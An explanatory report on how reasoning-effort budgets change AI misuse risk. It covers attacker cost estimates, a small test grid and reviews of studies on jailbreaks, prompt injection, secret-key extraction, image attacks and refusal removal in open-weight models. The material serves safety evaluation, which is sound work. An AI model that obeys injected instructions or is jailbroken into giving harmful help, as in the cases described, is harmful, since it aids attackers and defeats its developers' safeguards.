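# Reasoning Effort and Misuse Risk: Testing AI Models at the Budgets Attackers Can Use

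## Reasoning budgets and the three quantities behind misuse risk

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it replies, whereas an ordinary language model starts its reply immediately. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

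Users of most leading models can now choose how much reasoning the model does. Developers offer this choice because it affects speed and price. It also matters for assessing misuse, because it can change how a model responds to a request for harmful help and how good that help is.

### What the extra tokens do

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of thought that lead to good answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for that model, models trained this way learn to change strategy and catch their own errors.

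Longer reasoning helps because it gives the model more computation. Each token takes one pass through the network, and each pass performs a roughly fixed amount. A model that must give the product of two four-digit numbers immediately has only a few passes to compute it. If it writes down the partial products first, each becomes input for the next step, and a calculation too long for one pass becomes a series of short ones. The same applies to planning an experiment or finding a fault in a program, where the model can also try an approach and drop it if it fails.

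According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single response. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output, although customers cannot read them. Google also charges for the full reasoning and shows at most a summary. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and assessors should record it because the name of a setting is a poor guide to how many tokens the model used.

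Using more tokens does not always improve a model's answer. Anthropic says in *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain in capability at the "high" setting and that gains above it are uneven. It also warns that the top setting can lead the older Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some simpler tasks.

### Four kinds of budget

A reasoning budget is the amount of computation a model is allowed to use on a task after training, measured in tokens, turns, attempts or money. People use "more compute" to mean at least four different things, and a test that varies one may leave the others unchanged.

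The effort setting lets a user tell a model how much to reason, with values such as low, medium, high or max. It serves as guidance, so two requests at the same setting can use very different numbers of tokens as the model adapts to the difficulty of the task. OpenAI, for example, says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any given level. The setting can also affect more than reasoning. Anthropic applies it to every token of the response, including calls to tools such as a search engine or code interpreter, and Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort.

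A hard cap is the number of tokens at which generation stops. In the current OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, the cap covers both the reasoning and the visible reply, so a long chain of thought can use it up. OpenAI warns that a response may then end before any visible text appears, with the customer still paying, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. If a test combines high effort with a small cap, some answers will break off, and a careless grader will count them as refusals or failures of ability. The cap can be large; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

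A cap on reasoning alone is harder to find. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models came closest, with a "thinking budget" that could be set as high as 32,768 tokens on the Pro version. But Google notes that the model may overshoot or undershoot this budget, and Google Cloud calls it a "soft upper limit".

An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. The cap on output applies to each response, so agents need a separate count for the whole run. Whoever writes the loop sets the total number of tokens or turns that the run can use. Anthropic recommends its second-highest setting for tasks of more than 30 minutes with token budgets in the millions. It also offers "task budgets" for whole runs, but these are advisory. An attacker who writes the loop is limited mainly by money, patience and any restrictions the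 provider places on the account.

Parallel attempts are several runs at the same task, from which a person or program picks the best or most common answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes the "pro" version of GPT-5 as OpenAI's ordinary reasoning model with parallel computation added. OpenAI describes pro mode for its newer models more vaguely, as more model work than the standard mode, and lets customers choose it separately from the effort setting. Users can also make parallel attempts without a special product by sending the same request fifty times and keeping the best reply, if they can tell which is best.

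### Current controls and defaults

The default setting is the effort that a product or programming interface uses when the user doesn't choose one. The table gives the levels and defaults for programmers, taken from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and *Using GPT-6*; Anthropic's page on effort; and Google's guide to thinking in Gemini. For two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, the table uses information from Tinfoil, a company that hosts them. Other hosts may configure them differently.

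| Model | Levels on offer | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | low and above | medium recommended as a starting point |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
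| Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash (Google) | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | low, medium, high | high |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 (Tinfoil) | reasoning always on | max |

Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is newer than those in the table. Google opened it to developers on 10 November, according to its announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026). The firm ngrok, which passes requests on to AI models, confirms in *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026) that callers can pick a thinking level for each request.

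All the effort levels of the three large American developers guide how much a model reasons without strictly limiting it. OpenAI writes that the setting "guides" the model, and Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google does not promise that the "minimal" level, on the Gemini models that have one, turns reasoning off. The cap on output tokens is a strict limit, but the user sets that too, up to the model's maximum.

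Consumers also have a simpler version of this control. Anthropic's Claude app has an effort menu. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro users a slider and free users a "Think" button for harder questions. Two months later, Google replaced the Gemini app's single "extended thinking" option with low, medium and high levels, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

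Default reasoning effort also changes between model versions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the model did no reasoning unless the user asked for it, whereas OpenAI's models now usually default to medium. Google lowered the default from high to medium with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic did the same between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. An evaluator who compares two such versions without specifying the setting therefore tests them at different efforts. Setting both to "high" only partly solves the problem. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort levels are calibrated differently from Sonnet 5's, so the same setting means a different amount of reasoning.

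### What a misuse risk assessment estimates

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to do harm, for example to break into a computer network or make a pathogen. A misuse risk assessment estimates how much the model adds to the likelihood or severity of that harm. For example, a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could do this, but as a precaution treated the model as if it had met the threshold.

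To cause harm with a model's help, someone has to try, get an answer out of the model, find the answer good enough to use, and then carry out the plan. The reasoning budget mainly affects whether the model answers and how useful the answer is. How many people try, and how many have the laboratory, money or nerve to go on, are separate estimates.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline; classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies; monitoring of use; and measures against accounts, such as bans. A safeguard can work without producing a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 towards "safe completions", replies that help as far as policy allows, for instance by discussing a dangerous subject in general terms without usable detail. An evaluator therefore cannot count every reply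 that is not a refusal as a breach.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should withhold. It may be a role-play, a disguised request, or a long series of made-up examples in which an assistant complies. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the safeguards under test, whether or not the output is useful.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get the best performance a model can give. It includes careful prompts, suitable tools, repeated tries and sometimes further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it will be in the hands of a persistent user. The reasoning budget is part of elicitation, and among the easiest parts to get right.

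### The three quantities

Let *b* be the budget of one attempt at a harmful task: the effort setting, the cap, the turns allowed and any parallel runs. Three quantities may change with *b*.

- *s*(*b*) is the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards.
- *C*(*b*) is the success rate on the harmful task, or on a safe stand-in for it, of the unrestricted model, meaning the model with its safeguards out of the way.
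- *t*(*b*) is the jailbreak tax, the fraction of normal task performance that the model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

The chance that one attempt yields useful help is then

*P*(*b*) = *s*(*b*) × *C*(*b*) × (1 − *t*(*b*)).

An attack is useful only if it gets through, which happens with probability *s*, and the model then does the task properly. Without a jailbreak, the model would succeed at rate *C*. The jailbreak reduces that rate by a fraction *t*, leaving *C* × (1 − *t*). All three numbers must refer to the same kind of task, the same attack and the same budget, so a value of *s* from a quick chat test should not be multiplied by a value of *C* from a long agent run.

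Users of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can train the refusals away and run it without classifiers or monitoring, which puts *s* close to 1. If the retraining leaves the model's abilities intact, *t* is close to 0, and the formula reduces to approximately *C*(*b*) at any budget the user's hardware can support.

For a developer-hosted model, the factors may move in opposite directions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured attack success against two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning. In many settings, more reasoning reduced attack success towards zero. For realistic misuse requests it often did not, because an automated attacker kept finding wordings for which an answer was not clearly against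 policy. So *s* may fall with the budget or stay level, depending on the attack. *C* generally rises, which is why people pay for a higher setting. If raising the effort setting halves *s* but triples *C*, with *t* unchanged, useful help becomes one and a half times as likely, although a report on jailbreaks alone would show an improvement in safety.

The factors can also depend on one another. Zaremba and colleagues devised an attack called "think less", which is meant to make the model cut its reasoning short. With less reasoning, such an attack might succeed more often but also get worse answers. Both its success rate and a capability score from undisturbed runs would then overstate the danger.

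A test of one factor is therefore seldom enough to determine misuse risk. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model with known jailbreaks and found that 99.5% of its replies to prompts about non-violent crime were free of unsafe content. This is good evidence about *s* for those attacks, but it doesn't show how useful the other 0.5% of replies were or how well a new attack would have worked. A capability score shows what the model could do for someone who had already got past the safeguards, but not how likely they were to get past them.

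There is a useful exception. A product of three numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the smallest of them, so if an assessor can show that one factor, say *C*, stays negligible at every budget an attacker could reach, the other two hardly matter. A single run at the default setting is not enough to show this.

An assessor then has three questions to answer:

1. How does effort move *s*, *C* and *t*, and what happens to their product?
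2. Do tests at default settings understate the risk at the other settings on sale? OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the parallel "pro" version of GPT-5, on the ground that the results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies". Whether such an assumption holds is something one can measure.
3. Should the effort a user may choose depend on who the user is? Developers already vary the controls between free and paying customers for commercial reasons. They could also do so for safety, by access tier, a tier being a class of users with the same capabilities and restrictions, such as anonymous, paying or vetted users. The case for it depends on how much *P*(*b*) rises at the settings they would withhold, and on what legitimate users would lose.

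## Choosing which budgets to test

The chance of useful help, *P*(*b*), may differ at every budget, and no assessor can afford to measure it at all of them. The assessor therefore first has to decide whose budget the test should represent, which depends on the claim it has to support. If the claim is that a curious teenager will not get a working computer exploit out of a chatbot, testing the settings a teenager would use is enough. Making the same claim about a ransomware gang requires the assessor to spend what a gang would spend, or enough to estimate what that money would buy.

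### Three attackers and their costs

| Attacker | Budgets within reach | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | default effort, one reply at a time, perhaps ten rewordings | free, or about $0.20 a reply at programmers' prices |
| Paying user | every effort setting on sale, the longest replies, the provider's own agent products | up to about $5 a reply, or a monthly subscription |
| Funded group | all of these, plus its own agent software, hundreds of repeated runs, or an open-weight model on rented hardware | about $26 for a long agent run; thousands to millions of dollars in total |

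These estimates use the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2* has the same figures. At the output price, a default reply of 5,000 tokens costs 20 cents, and one that reaches Astra's limit of 128,000 tokens costs $5.12. OpenAI explains on a help page that higher effort does not change the price per token, so it raises the bill only when the model uses more tokens.

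Subscribers can use tokens worth far more than their monthly fee. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) reports that the developer Simon Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a $100-a-month plan. An assessor who treats the monthly fee as the paying user's budget will set that budget far too low.

For the funded group, suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra works for 200 turns. At each turn it writes 2,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and the transcript grows by 1,000 tokens. The model has to reread the transcript, which averages about 100,000 tokens, at every turn. OpenAI charges less for text it has recently processed and "cached", but charges extra to store it.

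- Output: 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 tokens, at $40 per million, cost $16.
- Rereading: 200 × 100,000 = 20 million tokens, at $0.40 per million, cost $8.
- Storing new text: 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 tokens, at $10 per million, cost $2.

The run costs $26, so fifty like it would cost $1,300. A million dollars would pay for more than 38,000, unless the provider closed the accounts first.

Budgets in dollars go out of date quickly. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for the previous version of Fable, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If token counts are also given, later readers can still work out what the same attacker could afford by then.

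### What a small budget can buy

A funded group can spend its money on more than longer answers. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University measured what an attacker could gain from 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Renting the chip for that long cost less than $36 at Amazon's prices.

They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and tested it on InterCode CTF. The benchmark consists of puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent's baseline was an average success rate of 58% on 36 test puzzles, with one attempt at each and at most 20 rounds of commands and results per attempt. The attacker had no outside help and no stronger model, only five ways of using the extra computation:

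- Repeated sampling means starting the task again until an attempt succeeds. Eight GPU-hours paid for up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds.
- More turns give the agent longer to correct itself. At 50 rounds the same money bought only five attempts, and the agent often got stuck repeating one command.
- To refine the prompt, the model reads its last failed attempt and rewrites the instructions for the next one. The budget allowed 15 iterations.
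- Self-training means fine-tuning the model on its own successes. The researchers used 33 successful runs on practice puzzles. Training and testing took 7.1 GPU-hours, which left enough for only a few repeats.
- To redesign the workflow, the model proposes new ways for the agent to plan and use its tools, and the attacker keeps whichever does best on the practice puzzles. Each round of this took about 2 GPU-hours.

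Refining the prompt worked best. Within the budget, it could raise the attacker's success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

The two rates are also measured differently. The baseline allows one attempt at each puzzle, whereas in the improved score a puzzle counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Counting any success is right for someone taking apart a program on their own computer, who can start afresh as often as they like, but wrong for an attack on a login page that locks the account after a few failures. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues allowed a single attempt and found that extra rounds stopped helping at 40, after 2.53 GPU-hours. So an assessor needs to know whether the target allows retries before choosing a number of attempts.

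The 40% figure comes from one older model on fairly easy puzzles and may be too low for current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the firm Irregular found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical cyber tests. The five methods are also not limited to open-weight models. Wei warns in a blog post on the study, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, that a provider greatly increases its exposure if it sells fine-tuning or allows repeated queries.

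### Writing down the attacker's resources

Eight GPU-hours is a deliberately small budget. OpenAI went to the other end of the scale before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They first set out who they were imitating:

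- Skill: the attacker has technical expertise and knows machine learning.
- Equipment: the attacker has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning.
- Data: the attacker can collect training material in the harmful field.
- Money: the attacker has a large compute budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars.
- Limit: the attacker cannot train a model of this standard from scratch.

The researchers ran every test at the highest effort setting. They also trained the model not to refuse, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its score on a general science benchmark.

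Stating the assumptions lets a reader dispute them one at a time. The data assumption is generous to a novice, since Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The equipment assumption is generous to nearly everyone, because they used OpenAI's own training software. But they gave the agent fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that more elaborate software might have improved its performance. Their finding that the retrained model generally stayed below OpenAI's o3 is therefore a good estimate for the attacker they described, but not an upper limit for every attacker.

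The study also shows that extra computation can help very little. On multiple-choice biology questions, taking the most common of several answers brought no improvement. In hacking tasks, having the model propose several next steps and choose the best produced only a small gain. Retrying whole tasks raised the success rate, but slowly. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

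### How far up to project

Possible test budgets range from $36 to a seven-figure sum, and one proposal is to choose among them by asking how much the attack is worth to the attacker. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a large enough payoff justifies heavy spending on an attack, so a model that looks safe in a modest test may be unsafe against someone who spends more. Cerruti wants evaluators to estimate risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly proposes plotting performance against compute and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

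The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let success be worth *V* to the attacker, let one attempt cost *c*, and let *p* be the chance that it works, which is *P*(*b*) at that budget. Another attempt is worth paying for as long as

*p* × *V* > *c*.

If an agent run costs $26 and a break-in would bring $100,000, the attacker can profit from a success rate as low as 1 in about 3,800. An assessor who made 100 independent runs and saw no success could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%, which is roughly a hundred times the rate the attacker needs. Few assessors can pay for thousands of runs on each task, so most have to measure at smaller budgets and extrapolate, as OpenAI did to get its figure of 367.

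The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, a run of failures against one target is evidence that the model cannot break it at all, and a sensible attacker will move on. Retries also give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the computational effort needed to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations that different attacks needed to reach a 50% success rate. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, an attack that used the model's internal gradients to search for a jailbreak took about 17 times as much computation as one that tried ready-made templates. The templates also succeeded more often within ten tries (94% against 73%). An attacker who cares about money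 would start with the templates, so a test that used only the gradient attack would make this model look harder to break than it is.

Without an upper limit on the budget, however, every model would count as dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows for any *p* above zero. Even a program that typed at random would eventually produce a working exploit, so finding that a model is dangerous at an unlimited budget does not distinguish it from other models.

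Real budgets are limited, and using more compute at run time is an inefficient way to make up for a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to reach the same score. It also finds that performance levels off at some number of tokens. That may not hold for hacking, since TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

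A harder objection is that the attacker could spend the money on something else. Someone with $100,000 can hire a hacker, buy a stolen password or use another model. In *the escape had a price tag*, dyb describes a 2021 study in *Risk Analysis* by Allodi, Massacci and Williams that fitted a model of "work-averse" attackers to two million attack signatures. In dyb's account, such attackers use the cheapest method that still works and are slow to replace their tools. If an AI model needs $50,000 of computation to do what a contractor would do for $5,000, its success at $50,000 adds little to the risk.

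The remedy is to compare the model with what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. The results will differ by field, because money spent on tokens can replace much of a hacker's labour but will not supply a pathogen or a laboratory.

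This objection is weaker for attackers who can't buy the alternative. A lone attacker may have money but no criminal contacts, and hiring an accomplice creates a witness. When the alternative is another AI model, the comparison can also hide a slow rise in danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a high level of risk without any one of them standing out. They recommend looking at absolute risk too.

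A reasonable upper budget is therefore the smallest of what the attacker has, what success is worth to them, and what their cheapest alternative would cost. Assessors can't know these amounts exactly, but they can state what they assume for each, as OpenAI did with its attacker's resources, and show how the result changes if the amount is ten times larger.

### A small test grid

Testers cannot cover every combination. Five effort settings, each with single and parallel attempts, in chat and as an agent, already make 20 cells before anyone has chosen an attack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators squeezed by rising compute costs, some of whom get far less time with models than they used to. Five cells are enough to cover the three attackers:

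| Test | Why include it | Settings | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort | safeguards may fail more often when the model reasons less | lowest level on sale, one reply | $0.04 for 1,000 tokens |
| Default effort | the casual user | setting left alone, one reply | $0.20 for 5,000 tokens |
| Highest effort | the paying user | top level, output cap at the model's maximum | up to $5.12 |
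| One long agent run | the funded group, and paying users with agent products | high effort, at least 200 turns, a token limit fixed in advance | about $26 |
| One set of parallel attempts | anyone who can retry, and buyers of "Pro" products, which developers sometimes release without separate safety tests | ten attempts at the highest effort | up to $51.20 |

The costs again use Astra's prices and leave out the small charge for the prompt. The third and fifth tests can share their runs. The average score of the ten attempts estimates how well a single attempt does at the highest effort. To get the result for an attacker who can recognise a good answer, the assessor should count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If the attacker can't check the answers, the assessor should score the most common one instead.

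With this saving, running the whole grid once with one attack costs at most about $77 a task, or $7,700 for a hundred tasks. For an open-weight model, the assessor should also run the grid on a copy with the refusals trained away, since a funded group would use that version.

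## Measuring how often attacks succeed at each budget

An assessor estimates *s*(*b*), the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards, by sending the same attacks to the model at each setting in the grid and counting the successes. The choice of attack, the output cap, the grader and random variation can each change that count more than the effort setting does, so most of the work is controlling for them.

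### Running the comparison

The assessor needs a list of harmful requests and a set of jailbreaks, and should use the same ones at every setting. Compliance rates on the requests have to leave room for a difference between settings to show. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried several standard collections on four open-weight reasoning models. The models complied with only 3% to 12% of the requests in AdvBench, an older collection, but with 45% to 91% of those in FORTRESS, which experts wrote to probe threats to national security and public safety. More effort can hardly lower a rate of 3%, so the researchers used the harder collections.

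A fixed list of prompts makes budgets easy to compare, but a real attacker who meets a refusal will try something else. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview both ways. They had 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, work on the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The red-teamers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then ran those prompts at the other four levels.

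| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the 80 prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

The top three levels look the same on reused prompts, but people who could adapt their prompts needed about 40% more attempts at level 5 than at level 4. A test with a fixed list of prompts would not have shown this difference.

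Everything except effort should stay the same, including the model version, system instructions, tools and cap. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that attack success against GPT-5.4-mini dropped substantially, though not to zero, when the researchers switched from the default settings to medium effort. But they also changed which OpenAI programming interface they used, so the effort setting may not account for the whole drop.

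To avoid cutting off replies, Ri and colleagues ended any reasoning that reached 16,384 tokens and made the model answer. At most 0.88% of replies needed this. An assessor usually can't do this on a hosted model, so the results should include the share of replies that were cut off, as a separate figure for each setting.

Filters that stop requests before they reach the model can also distort a comparison between effort settings. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack succeeded on 14.0% of harmful requests to GPT-5 at minimal effort, 23.0% at low effort and none at medium. The zero is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI's interface rejected most of the medium-effort requests with an error message and returned no model output. The researchers suspected a separate safeguard. A provider may also tighten its restrictions on an account that keeps sending attacks.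 If the assessor tests the settings one after another, the last one may then look the safest, so it is better to mix requests at different settings in random order.

Repeating each prompt matters because the model picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. Ri and colleagues drew 32 replies to every prompt when they compared models with reasoning on and off. Ehghaghi and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds. Their results also show why a report should include the number of tries. Two versions of one model ended with similar success rates, but the attacker needed about 11 trillion more arithmetic operations to reach a 50% success rate against one than against the other.

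Evaluators must then decide which replies count as successes. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, checked automatic graders against 1,440 outputs labelled by hand. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" did worst, with a precision of 60%, meaning that four in ten of the outputs it marked as harmful were not. This method is especially unreliable for reasoning models, which may write "this is illegal" in their reasoning whether or not they go on to comply. Single language models caught nearly all the harmful outputs but also flagged many harmless ones. When Yang counted an output as harmful only if three models agreed, precision came close to 100%. Requiring all three to agree will miss some harmful replies, but comparisons between settings can still hold if the grading is equally strict at each one.

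The same graders should also mark the model's replies to harmless requests that look suspicious, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

For *n* independent attempts with success rate *s*, a 95% confidence interval is roughly

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

For the red-teamers' reused prompts, this gives intervals of 25% to 47% at the lowest level and 10% to 28% at the highest. The drop between the two is probably real, but the differences among the top three levels are far too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, an assessor would need about 900 independent attempts at each setting. Ten replies to each of 90 prompts would not be enough, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Assessors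 usually account for this with the bootstrap, as Ri and colleagues did. A program draws a new sample of prompts from the original list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Using the same prompts at every setting also narrows the interval for the difference between settings.

### Where more reasoning protects

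The main evidence that reasoning protects models against attacks comes from OpenAI's January 2025 experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini. Zaremba and colleagues mostly chose tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two marks. The attacker controlled that text and won if the model answered with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

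The researchers then varied the attacker's resources in three kinds of attack. The first filled the prompt with made-up examples of the wrong behaviour, and its resources were measured by the length of the text. In the second, another model had up to 25 tries and learned from its failures. The third, which requires access to the model's parameters, optimised the input numerically, and its resources were measured by the number of optimisation steps. Success rates rose with the attacker's resources and fell as the model reasoned more. With the made-up examples, the success rate for any fixed length of text tended to zero as reasoning increased. The numerical attack was harder to stop and, with enough optimised input, still worked well at the highest reasoning levels tested.

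Attack success sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often. The researchers think the model lacked the computation to do what the attacker wanted at the lowest levels. A misuse test could show the same pattern if the harmful task is hard, and the low success rate at the lowest effort would then mean that the model was unable to do the task.

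Reasoning also protected the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The researchers inserted orders to reply "COMPROMISED" into a website and had the model answer a question using that site. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

The researchers took 60 requests for harmful help that broke OpenAI's policies from the StrongREJECT benchmark, applied 35 known jailbreaks to each, and scored the worst tenth of the replies. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests freely succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning.

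The researchers' explanation is ambiguity. In one example, the model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but when asked how people had done it in the past, it gave a general account of copying and paraphrasing. The grader counted this as a failure, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in the reply and blamed a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy. That excuses the model only if the information is harmless. Otherwise, the policy has a gap that lets an attacker get harmful information by rewording the request.

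Zaremba and colleagues also list what a model needs to resist an attack. It must tell instructions apart from data. A safety policy must exist, and the model must know it and apply it to the case at hand. Extra reasoning helps the model apply the policy. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who may reach better decisions with more time but cannot repair a badly drafted law.

Some later results fit this account. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches them to recall the safety rules and check a request against them before answering. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested one jailbreak at several effort levels and found that its success rate against GPT-5 fell from a baseline of 99.0% to 33.7% at low effort, where the model used about 600 reasoning tokens. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, the rate fell to zero at high effort.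 The paper credits deliberative alignment. The zero applies only to that jailbreak, but the attack in *Jailbreak-Zero* succeeded on 87.5% of requests to the same model, so switching attacks can erase the apparent benefit of higher effort.

*RAPO* (2026) classified each sentence of models' reasoning by whether it was about safety. Safety sentences made up a significantly larger share of the reasoning in refusals than in successful jailbreaks, and their share shrank as the attacks became more complex. This supports the idea that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length, but it doesn't prove it, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

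### Replication on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and asked for its final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" so it would continue.

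As QwQ-32B's reasoning budget grew, the share of instructions planted by prompt injection that it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret key from its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. However, more reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget, although the largest budget was 160 times the smallest.

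The difference may come from the instructions. In the injection test, the researchers told the model not to follow any other orders in the data, so it could find the rule in its prompt and apply it. For harmful requests, it had to rely on what it had learned about safety in training, and the requests were often open to interpretation. This explanation matches the pattern in OpenAI's experiments.

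McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose a more general condition in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. They noticed that reasoning had done little to protect the version of o1 that reads images from subtly altered pictures, which fooled it 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning OpenAI tested. They hypothesize that a model can apply a safety rule to an attack only if its training has prepared it to understand inputs like that attack, so extra computation helps most where the model is already fairly robust.

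To test this, they took three related models that read images, which had received little, moderate or heavy training against such attacks. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to try to make the model repeat an insult written in it. The instruction made the heavily trained model much harder to attack, had no clear effect on the moderately trained one and made the least trained one easier to attack. In a separate test, a reasoning model built on GPT-OSS-20B gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. None of these tests involved requests for harmful help. If the hypothesis also holds for such requests, raising effort would widen the gap between well and poorly trained models, and a result from one developer's model would be a poor guide to another's.

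### Where more reasoning exposes

Yang's study, by contrast, found that attacks nearly always succeeded more often with thinking on. It compared thinking and non-thinking modes across nine models, using four jailbreak methods and two collections of harmful requests. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, thinking raised the success rate of one method from 22.9% to 40.2% and of another from 0.8% to 9.2%. However, with thinking on, one method succeeded less often against the smaller Qwen3-1.7B (55.2%, compared with 75.6% with thinking off), and another did worse against Alibaba's hosted Qwen model.

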